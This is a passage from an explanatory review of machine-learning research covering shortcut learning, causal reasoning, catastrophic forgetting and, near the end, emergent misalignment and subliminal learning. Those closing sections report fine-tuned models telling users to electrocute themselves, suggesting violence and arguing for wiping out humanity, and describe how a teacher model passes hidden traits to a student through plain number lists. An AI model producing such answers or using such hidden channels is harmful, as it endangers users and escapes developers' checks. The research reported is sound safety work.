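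Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose surface patterns of this kind and write each one as a yes-or-no test that a computer can run. They kept the patterns that correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrote examples to remove a pattern without changing how the two sentences were related, and another language model checked the result. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell, the classifier had been using the pattern. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, and RoBERTa on six. For classifiers that judge whether a text is positive or negative, the method found no pattern that the classifiers relied on, and training against the unused patterns didn't help.

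They also found suspicious patterns in RewardBench2, a collection of preference data for reward models, which score chatbots' answers. Here they searched only the data, so it is unclear whether any reward model uses these patterns.

A model can ignore a correlation even if it has no exceptions in the training data. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound. In each data set, one kind always came with a second sound that was absent from the other four. For example, every recording of liquid also contained a woman speaking. When they tested that classifier on recordings of liquid without speech, its score fell from 0.85 to 0.58, where guessing would give about 0.5. Scores also fell for applause without laughter, birds without wind and cars without male speech.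 But a classifier trained on dogs with a ticking clock did equally well without the clock, perhaps because barking is easier to recognise than ticking.

Testing on recordings without the second sound works only if someone already suspects that sound. So the researchers also searched for shortcuts without specifying a sound in advance. They extracted the moments that most influenced each classifier's decision, had several audio models describe them, and used a language model to find recurring descriptions. This identified "laughter" as a shortcut for applause, and speech as a shortcut for both cars and liquid. For birds, it produced only "continuous sound", so someone would have to listen to the recordings to discover the wind. It correctly found no clock shortcut for dogs.

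### How well do repairs work?

Delzer and Bender compared five ways to correct image classifiers that rely on a shortcut. In most of their data sets, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of the images of at least one class. They used only 1,000 images for training and validation (choosing settings), so each group of exceptions had eight training images and two validation images. In one task, the network had to recognise smiling faces, which usually had a bolder watermark than the others. It classified 94% of the validation images correctly, but only 51% of the test images, which contained equal numbers of each combination of expression and watermark.

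The five methods were:

- **Reweighting groups** (Group DRO) gives more weight in training to the groups with the highest loss.
- **Retraining the last layer** (Deep Feature Reweighting) keeps the rest of the network and refits only its last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- **Removing a direction** finds the pattern in the network's internal numbers that goes with the shortcut, and removes it from every image's representation.
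- **Penalising a direction** finds the same pattern, but adds a term to the loss that makes the network less sensitive to it.
- **Counterfactual images** are copies of the training images that a generator has altered until the classifier changes its answer. If a teacher judges that the true class is still the same, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

The last three use methods for explaining a model's decisions. The accuracies in the table weight each group equally, so guessing would get 50%.

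| Method | Smiling faces | Tumours in tissue | Ovarian follicles | Average over nine data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 51.3% | 55.3% | 72.5% | 64.7% |
| Retraining the last layer | 57.5% | 63.2% | 82.7% | 68.8% |
| Reweighting groups | 56.3% | 72.6% | 79.2% | 71.3% |
| Removing a direction | 65.9% | 72.1% | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| Penalising a direction | 68.7% | 81.3% | 79.8% | 78.9% |
| Counterfactual images | 79.6% | 78.7% | 83.9% | 84.1% |

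Bender is one of the inventors of the counterfactual method, which did best. The method also had an advantage in these tests, because the teacher was another network that had trained on balanced data. In practice, the teacher would be a human expert. On a second version of the tumour data, the method brought no improvement, and the researchers couldn't work out why.

Retraining the last layer, however, was at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend using images the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender reused 32 training images in most tests. The network usually classified all of these correctly already, which left little to learn. On the follicle data, with 93 images per group, the method came second. The ranking therefore applies mainly to cases with very few exceptions.

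This method also assumes that the network has learned the true feature but gives it too little weight. LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations support that assumption when exceptions are fairly common. Their theory suggests that when exceptions are extremely rare, the network may barely learn the true feature, leaving little to reweight.

### What a repair needs to know in advance

All of these methods except the counterfactual one need group labels, which record whether the shortcut is present in each image, so someone has to know what the shortcut is before the repair begins. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels with a method that sorts images by which parts influenced the classifier. It worked reliably only when the shortcut was background brightness in simple artificial images. When the shortcut was a person's gender, it produced no usable labels. In the smiling task, only 20% of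 the images it placed in one group of exceptions belonged there. With these labels, the accuracy of penalising a direction fell from 68.7% to 57.0%.

Ravuru and Srivastava had more success with text, because their yes-or-no tests can label every training example automatically. They used these labels to retrain the last layer of a classifier for toxic comments. Its accuracy on the group it classified worst reached 70.1%, the same as with labels made by hand.

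Choosing between repaired models also requires group labels. When a group of exceptions has two validation images, a model can get both right by luck, and Delzer and Bender found that the best model on the validation images often wasn't the best on the test images. Gourabathina and colleagues point out that even methods described as working without group labels, such as Just Train Twice, usually require them for choosing settings.

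Reweighting the training data to help the worst-performing known group can harm a group that nobody has identified. Suppose a model has error rates of 10%, 20% and 10% in three groups, and the third is unidentified. Reweighting might lower the second rate to 15% and raise the third to 25%. Training would count this as an improvement because it measures only the highest error rate among the known groups. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that for at least one choice of omitted group, either no solution beats ordinary training by that measure, or some solution that is best by that measure is worse for the omitted group than ordinary training.

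Their own method needs no group labels. It looks for examples where the model gave the correct label a low probability, finds the patterns in the model's internal numbers where these examples concentrate, and adjusts the model only along those patterns. On intensive-care records, this raised accuracy in the worst group from 72.1% to 78.2%. On records of heart patients, it rose only from 93.3% to 94.2%. A complete list of groups may also become outdated. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the groups of patients that mattered changed with new variants, vaccination and treatment.

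## Do models learn only correlations, or also causes?

The pneumonia models correctly predicted that asthma patients had a low risk, but using that prediction to guide treatment would be dangerous. To predict the effect of changing something, a model needs information about causes, which records of what usually happens may not contain.

### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award largely for his work on reasoning with probabilities, sorts questions into three levels. In The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, a podcast interview, he explains them with smoking:

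- **Seeing.** How long will people live, given that they smoke heavily? Records of smokers and non-smokers can answer this. In symbols, it asks for P(Y | X), the probability of Y among cases where X happened.
- **Doing.** How long would people live if someone made them smoke five packs a day? This asks for P(Y | do(X)), where "do" means that someone sets X from outside. An experiment can answer it.
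- **Imagining otherwise.** A man of 80 smokes five packs a day and is still alert. Would he be as alert if he had never smoked? Researchers call this a *counterfactual* question.

Even a perfect experiment may not answer the third kind of question. Suppose a trial finds that half the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure the half who would have stayed ill and harm the half who would have recovered. The trial's results would be the same in both cases, but a patient who took the drug and got well would have recovered without it only in the first.

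### A barometer and a storm

In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), Pearl complains that algebra has no way to express that a coming storm makes the barometer fall, and not the other way round. Tables of data have the same problem. Here are invented records for 100 days:

| | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| Needle low | 18 | 2 |
| Needle high | 2 | 78 |

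At least two stories fit them:

- The storm moves the needle. Storms come on 20% of days, and the needle is low on 90% of stormy days and 2.5% of the others.
- The needle moves the weather. The needle is low on 20% of days, and a storm comes on 90% of those days and 2.5% of the others.

Low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also goes with storms. A model trained on log loss predicts a 90% chance of a storm when the needle is low, which would be just as correct if the needle itself caused storms. Suppose someone holds the needle down every day. If the needle only responds to air pressure, storms still come on 20% of days, but if it causes storms, they come on 90%. A million more days of records with the needle left alone wouldn't help to choose between these explanations, because both predict the same records.

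A result called the causal hierarchy theorem makes this general. Without further assumptions, observations almost never settle every question about interventions.

### Curve fitting and causal parrots

Pearl concluded in 2018 that "all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting". He was impressed by how many problems curve fitting had solved, but thought that a machine without a causal model couldn't work out what would happen if, for example, a government banned cigarettes.

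Chatbots then began to answer such questions, often correctly. In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues proposed that chatbots can do this because their training text states the causal facts. A researcher could discover that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places and applying a method that can infer which affects the other under certain assumptions, such as a straight-line relation with noise that doesn't follow a bell curve. A language model instead learns it from text such as Wikipedia, and can give the right answer because the words of the answer tend to follow the words of the question. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that this accounts for every correct causal answer a language model gives. It would also explain why models repeat false causal claims.

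They couldn't test the whole conjecture, since that would require tracing each answer to the training text. Instead they tested how well models answered questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-3 got 9 of 20 right. With worked examples in the prompt it got all 20, but the examples also showed how to answer the questions. GPT-4 got all 20 without examples, though its training data may have included the questions.

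Another set of questions used invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-3 got none of the six right and GPT-4 got all six. The answers could not have come from an encyclopedia, which is some evidence against the strictest reading of the conjecture. But each question stated the causal links, so the model only had to combine them, which takes logic but is much easier than discovering the links.

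### What text and trial and error add

In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), Pearl says he had to reconsider his argument because he had overlooked that text can contain causal information. For example, the text a model learns to predict may include the sentence "holding the needle down doesn't bring a storm", which reports an intervention. The causal hierarchy theorem still holds, but it doesn't stop a model from learning about interventions when its data describe them.

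Pearl tried ChatGPT on a problem from his book in which two soldiers fire at a prisoner on a captain's signal. The problem asks whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had held his fire. After several prompts, ChatGPT explained that the second soldier's shot would have killed him anyway, and Pearl gave the answer an A+. He still thought that ChatGPT had no causal model and would need the same help with a problem about inoculations that had the same structure.

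So both sides can accept that language models contain causal information, but they disagree about whether models can apply it to cases nobody has described.

Reinforcement learning provides causal information more directly, because the data include the results of the policy's own actions. If a policy could move the barometer needle, the data would soon show that moving it doesn't make storms more frequent. Pearl puts reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". He argues that a program that has tried two chess moves learns which is better, but learns nothing about a third move or about the effect of combining two actions. This seems too strong for neural networks, which generalise to positions that weren't in their training data. AlphaZero, for example, plays well even when it chooses moves it hasn't tried before, although its programmers gave it the rules of chess, which are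 a complete causal model of the game.

### Robust agents and causal models

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked what an agent must have learned if it keeps making good decisions when its environment changes.

A skipper checks a barometer before deciding whether to sail. Sailing is worth 1 in fair weather and −1 in a storm, and staying in port is worth 0, so the skipper should sail if the chance of a storm is below 50%. The skipper normally stays in port when the needle is low. Then someone announces that they are holding the needle down. If storms move the needle, the chance of a storm is 20% and the skipper should sail. If the needle moves the weather, the chance of a storm is 90% and the skipper should stay in port. The choices of a skipper who always decides correctly after such announcements therefore show whether the weather moves the needle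 or the needle moves the weather.

The decisions also reveal probabilities. Suppose that storms move the needle, and someone announces that, besides holding it down, they will cause a storm with probability q. The skipper should stop sailing when

0.2 + 0.8q = 0.5

which gives q = 0.375. Anyone who sees the skipper switch at 0.375 can calculate backwards that storms normally come on 20% of days. Richens and Everitt's proof uses switching points like this one to reconstruct the causal links and probabilities for everything that influences the payoff.

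The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent decides well after a very large set of changes. Any variable in the environment may be set to a fixed value or altered by a fixed rule, and the changes may be mixed at random.
- The agent knows what has changed. (Coping with unannounced changes would be harder, so it would require at least as much knowledge.)
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. This fits a diagnosis but not driving a car.
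- The best decision depends on the environment, and the environment isn't one of a few finely balanced exceptions.

If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best ones, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links.

No existing model is known to meet these conditions, and the X-ray models that failed at other hospitals clearly didn't. The theorem also supports part of Pearl's case. If the training data fit both explanations of the barometer, no learning algorithm can produce the robust skipper from those data without further assumptions. Richens and Everitt themselves note that having a reason to learn a causal model doesn't help if the data can't identify one.

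### General agents and world models

In a second theorem, Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that an agent that pursues many goals in an unchanging environment must have learned a *world model* (*General agents contain world models*, 2025). Here, the term means the probability of each next state of the environment, given the current state and the agent's action. Researchers use it loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among its meanings.

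The proof extracts these probabilities by offering the agent a choice of goals. Suppose a robot's step on ice succeeds with some unknown probability. The robot may aim for at most 30 successes in 50 attempts, or for more than 30. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, and repeating the offer with numbers other than 30 narrows down the probability. The error in each recovered probability is at most

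√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P is the true probability and n is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in a row. The agent's failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For P = 0.5, n = 51 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.10. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the limit rises only to 0.14. But for a rare event with P = 0.01, a perfect agent's error could be 0.02, twice the probability itself. Even capable agents may therefore know little about rare events.

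The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules don't change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it sees the state completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the conclusion to agents that see only part of the state. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but a similar procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

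The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also doesn't apply to agents that optimize only for the next step, and Richens and colleagues prove that such agents need no world model.

The world model also contains less causal knowledge than the first theorem requires. It must include the effects of the agent's own actions. But if the needle and the storm change in the same time step, the agent can plan using how likely each combination of the two is, without knowing which one affects the other. Coping with new environments therefore takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

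### Boards inside an Othello network

The best-known evidence that prediction can produce an internal model comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. In a 2022 experiment described by Richens and Everitt, Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves to predict legal next moves. The lists did not show the board, but researchers could read the positions of the discs from the numbers inside the model. When they edited those numbers to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match, even for boards unlike any in the training games.

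In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models use the board when they learn something new. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the models on small sets of labelled games. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different boards different labels.

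A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training four other kinds of network to predict moves raised the first score but lowered the second.

A further test, in which the researchers trained a model to output the board, suggests why. The model often got some discs wrong, but its incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. It had recovered as much of the board as its original task required. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, in which the edited boards were judged by their effect on legal moves.

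### Orbits without Newton

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly and explained more than 99.99% of the variance in systems it hadn't seen. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, using the geometry of ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits with a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies and r is the distance between them.

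To test whether the transformer had taken the same step, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best summarised its predictions. In five samples of solar systems they found five different formulas, all nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

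The comparison put the transformer at a disadvantage, because a light planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the transformer had little chance of inferring that mass. But this can't explain why three of the five formulas left out the distance, which the transformer could calculate from the positions in its input.

The simulation also ignored the planets' pull on one another, so the transformer could make perfect predictions using ellipses alone, without learning about a force. The experiment shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee knowledge of the causal law, though it leaves open whether other training would produce that knowledge. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law of gravity, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) says the reason for the transformer's failure is unclear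 and looks for it in the network's inductive biases, the kinds of rule it tends to learn.

All of this is consistent with Richens's theorems. The orbit model never acted or pursued a goal, and predicting the next position is the kind of one-step task for which an agent needs no world model.

### Proofs that nobody had written

If models only repeated what people had written, they couldn't solve problems that no person had solved. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented results from the company's models in mathematics, computer science and physics. One is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Another result disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis,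 which held that a standard kind of logic puzzle takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case.

The models can't have copied these proofs, because nobody had written them. This refutes the strong claim that such systems can only reproduce their training data. A weaker claim, that they recombine known ideas and rules of inference, may well be true. But most human proofs do the same, so this doesn't show what the models can't do. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, mathematicians have already built on an AI disproof from May 2026 of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points.

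The proofs are much weaker evidence about causes. A theorem follows from axioms and definitions, so a model given these has all the information it needs, however hard the proof is to find. But no amount of reasoning can work out the direction of cause between the needle and the storm from the table of 100 days, because the table doesn't contain enough information. The proofs don't show that predicting human text is enough either, because a model trained with checkable rewards also learns from its own solutions.

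The published results are also only a selection of the problems OpenAI tried. In August 2026, thezvi quoted Noam Brown of OpenAI in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success. A correct proof also may not explain much to its readers. Yuen complains in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that one of the earlier AI proofs has pages of routine preparation and then introduces its central idea as if it were obvious. He adds that the computer-checked version gives him no understanding. OpenAI itself calls the October manuscripts a form of "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

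Pearl would instead test a language model by giving it raw records of patients, smoking and cancer, without access to articles that interpret them, and letting it propose experiments. He doubts that today's models would succeed. Smoking is a poor subject for this test, though, because the models' training data already includes the answer. A stricter test would use an invented world whose causes nobody has written about, so that the model has to intervene to find them.

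## What changes when a trained model is trained further?

Developers rarely train a model only once. They may want to add a skill, correct a habit or adapt a chatbot to legal work, and they usually do so by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, narrower data set. The learning algorithm updates the weights in the same way as before, but it starts from the trained weights and lowers the loss on the new examples. These updates don't protect the model's existing abilities unless someone mixes in old examples or adds a penalty to the loss.

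The effect of further training depends on whether the examples are new. More passes over the same data don't change how the loss depends on the weights, so the weights keep moving towards a better fit to the same examples. New data change that relationship, and weights that were ideal for the old examples may fit the new ones poorly.

### Grokking: more passes over the same data

Further training can improve a network even after it gets every training example right. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small, artificially generated data sets and found that some went from chance accuracy to perfect accuracy on new cases long after they had fitted the training set. The smaller the training set, the more steps this took. The network that adds numbers on circles, described earlier, also learned this way.

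The usual explanation involves *weight decay*, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Once the training loss is close to zero, fitting the examples barely changes the weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. A network that has memorised its examples typically needs larger weights than one that computes the answers by a general procedure, so weight decay gradually removes the memorised part. If each step removes 0.1% of every weight, a weight that no longer helps to fit the examples takes about 690 steps to halve. Nanda and colleagues followed the addition network through training and found that the circular procedure developed gradually while the network was still failing on new pairs, and that the sudden improvement came when the memorised part faded.

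*Omnigrok* (2022) describes the same delay as a mismatch between the loss on training data and the loss on new cases. Networks with large weights can fit the training data well and still do badly on new cases. A network that starts with large weights therefore fits the training data quickly, then drifts slowly towards smaller weights that also generalise. *Omnigrok* also reports grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker there and needed a slightly unusual set-up. So an overfitted model won't necessarily improve if its developers keep training it.

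### Forgetting with two weights

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned case A, with inputs (1, 0) and target 1, and its weights are (1, 0). Someone then trains it only on case B, with inputs (1, 1) and target 3. The model predicts 1 for B, so the derivative of the squared error with respect to each weight is 2 × (1 − 3) × 1 = −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights rise by 0.4.

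| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Prediction for A (target 1) | Prediction for B (target 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 2.28 |
| End | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both inputs of B are 1, so the two weights always rise by the same amount. The model learns B perfectly but gets A wrong, although the weights (1, 2) would have fitted both. Researchers call a severe loss of old abilities *catastrophic forgetting*.

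The model forgot A because gradient descent had no information about A. The model had room for both cases, since some weights 2 away from the starting point fit both. Its weights also didn't move unusually far. They ended at (2, 1), which is 1.41 from the starting point and closer to it than any other weights that fit B.

### Replay, penalties and low-rank updates

The most direct remedy is *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training data. When the training data includes both A and B, the loss is lowest at (1, 2), and gradient descent moves the parameters there.

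Another remedy is to penalize change, but the result depends on which changes are penalized. Suppose the loss is the squared error on B plus the squared change in both weights. Training then ends at (1.67, 0.67), and the predictions for A and B are both wrong by 0.67. This penalty reduces forgetting only by reducing learning too. Penalizing changes to w₁ alone works much better. Case A doesn't use w₂, so training can fit B by changing only w₂, and it again ends at (1, 2). *Elastic weight consolidation*, a method from 2017, follows this principle by estimating how much each weight matters for the old task and penalizing changes to the important ones most.

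A penalty can also apply to changes in the model's predictions on old inputs, regardless of how the weights change. For language models, the usual measure of change is the *KL divergence*, the average of ln(p/q) over one model's outputs, where p is the probability that model gives to an output and q is the probability the other model gives to it. It is zero if the two models give the same probabilities.

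A language model can write a substitute for its old training data, which companies often keep secret. The substitute can then be used for replay or for penalties on predictions. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a small model on addition, then on reversing digits, sorting them, and addition with remainders. Its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. When they had the model write examples of its old tasks before learning each new task, and mixed these into the training data, its accuracy on the earlier tasks did not fall.

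They also tried this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta. Given only the marker that begins a text, it wrote passages about clinical trials and Cinderella, much like the web pages in pretraining data. They then fine-tuned it to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while applying a KL penalty on such passages. It learned Verilog and forgot almost nothing. Passages from another model's pretraining data worked equally well with the KL penalty. But when the researchers used those passages as ordinary training text, the model forgot more than with no replay, perhaps because it had two new kinds of text to learn.

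Replay can't help if the model lacks the capacity for both tasks. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter, and it could not be good at English and Spanish at once. Old and new behaviour can also conflict in the same situations. Using a simple mathematical model of this conflict, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the old behaviour ends up exactly as frequent as its share of the training data. If a tenth of the data is replay, the trained model behaves in the old way a tenth of the time.

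*Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, fine-tunes a model by training far fewer numbers. It leaves the original table of weights unchanged and adds a correction, made by multiplying two thin tables whose width is called the rank. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A low-rank correction can still cause forgetting. The change from (1, 0) to (2, 1) followed a single direction, and it spoiled case A. Studies disagree about whether LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, as people often expect. Marek and colleagues and an earlier study by Biderman and colleagues both found that LoRA led to less learning, but the first found more forgetting and the second found less.

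### RL's Razor

The way a model learns a new task may also affect how much it forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else wrote. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot model on picking up a can. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and performance on others. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but lowered scores on the unrelated tests much more.

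Their explanation is that reinforcement learning works with answers the model already gives. Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and two wrong ones, C and D:

| Answer | Original model | After strengthening its own right answers | After copying examples that all say B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| B (right) | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| C (wrong) | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| D (wrong) | 20% | 0% | 0% |

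Both new models are always right. The first gives each right answer twice its original probability, so its KL divergence from the original model is ln 2, or 0.69. The second gives B ten times its original probability, so its divergence is ln 10, or 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training ends at the always-right policy with the smallest divergence from the starting point. They named this tendency RL's Razor.

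They then checked whether the divergence predicts forgetting. In a toy task, a small network that could classify digits and clothes learned to tell even digits from odd ones, with any digit of the right kind counting as correct. The KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variance in how much the network forgot about clothes when it was averaged over the original model's outputs, and 93% in the other direction, which the table uses. The size of the weight changes explained at most 58%. When they chose the labels to make the divergence as small as possible, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. For language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variance in forgetting.

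*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives another reason why training a model to copy correct answers can make it worse at older tasks. In a simple linear model, training on examples also fits their style, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on those tasks. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness does not reward one style over another.

In other experiments, too, reinforcement learning often caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot models learned one task after another with little forgetting when trained by reinforcement learning, but forgot badly when trained by supervised fine-tuning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a language model's internal circuits, though the model learned the new task more slowly.

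The proposed law has held up less well. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so divergence accounted for 27% of the variance in forgetting. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), more divergence went with more forgetting on one task, but often with less on another. That test used only six fine-tuned versions of each model per task, so the negative correlations may be noise.

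### Could a lower learning rate do the same?

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ in many ways besides who writes the answers. To test the effect of that difference alone, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, trained small models to match the token probabilities of larger ones. They used texts written by either the small or the large model and kept the rest of the procedure the same. Which model had written the texts made little difference to forgetting, but the learning rate made a large one. Average scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at a low rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at a rate five times as high. Training on the small model's own texts did help it with harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle.

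Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found the same in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, a model scored 1.03 points lower on a tool-use task but kept 9.27 points more of its earlier performance. In their one comparison with reinforcement learning, well-tuned supervised fine-tuning matched it on the new task and forgot essentially nothing.

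These results make it hard to argue that a model must train on its own answers to avoid forgetting. They don't fully account for the original finding, because Shenfeld and colleagues had also varied the settings of both methods. Tuning also doesn't always close the gap between the methods. On questions from the American bar exam, the best compromise Joshi and colleagues found for supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere, while a method that trains on the model's own answers gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Still, a lower learning rate is the easiest thing for a developer to try first, as long as someone measures the old skills as well as the new one. A developer who chooses settings by the new task's score alone can end up with a model that has forgotten a great deal.

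### Insecure code and unrelated answers

In the two-weight example, training on B changed the prediction for A because both cases use w₁. In a language model, most weights affect many kinds of answers, so training on a narrow subject can change answers about unrelated ones.

The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them, then asked it questions unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and argued for wiping out humanity. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives the original rates of such answers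 as about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the later GPT-4.1. The rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, was 4.7%.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as teaching material had this effect, so flaws in the code are not enough to cause it. The effect seems to depend on what the examples suggest about the character of whoever is answering.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the model on wrong advice in any of eight fields, such as health, law or car maintenance, made it broadly misaligned. They compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning and found that one they called a "toxic persona" had become more active. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the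 fine-tuned models reduced them. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment. A reward contains far less information than a written answer, so training probably strengthened a persona that was already there.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activates such features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. Wang and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on answers written by people had little effect, except when the original model was already slightly misaligned or fine-tuning had made it slightly incoherent.

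Drake and Eberstadt argue that learning to write insecure code strengthens a malicious persona because the persona is a shortcut. A general shift towards a malicious character makes insecure code more probable, and so lowers the loss, with a small change to the weights. If training can change the weights freely, the model can learn the coding flaws directly, without the shortcut. In Qwen2.5-32B, LoRA on insecure code led to 3.4% misaligned answers, and full fine-tuning on the same data led to 0.3%. *Inoculation*, which adds an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, removes the reason for the shortcut. In one run, it cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero.

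However, the account doesn't hold everywhere. Full fine-tuning on openly bad medical advice did cause broad misalignment, in about 19% of answers. The rate rose to 28% when the researchers pushed the model away from the persona during that training.

### How easily does it go away?

Wang and colleagues reversed the effect of training on insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first found that a model trained on risky financial advice went back to normal after 40 examples of safe advice, and then resisted attempts to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They used a different model and data set, so their result doesn't directly contradict Wang and colleagues' finding,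 but a quick repair may depend partly on superficial features of the data, such as answer length.

The rates are also hard to compare. Many studies ask only a few questions and have another language model grade the answers, and changing the grader or its thresholds can change the rate considerably. Domingues and colleagues therefore measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, with 3,202 test items, in eight models that they fine-tuned on 13 data sets. Some models with the same overall rate misbehaved in different ways. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no change, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the misbehaviour.

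### A favourite animal passed on in numbers

Insecure code is at least recognisably bad. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data look harmless. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Remove every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
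3. Fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

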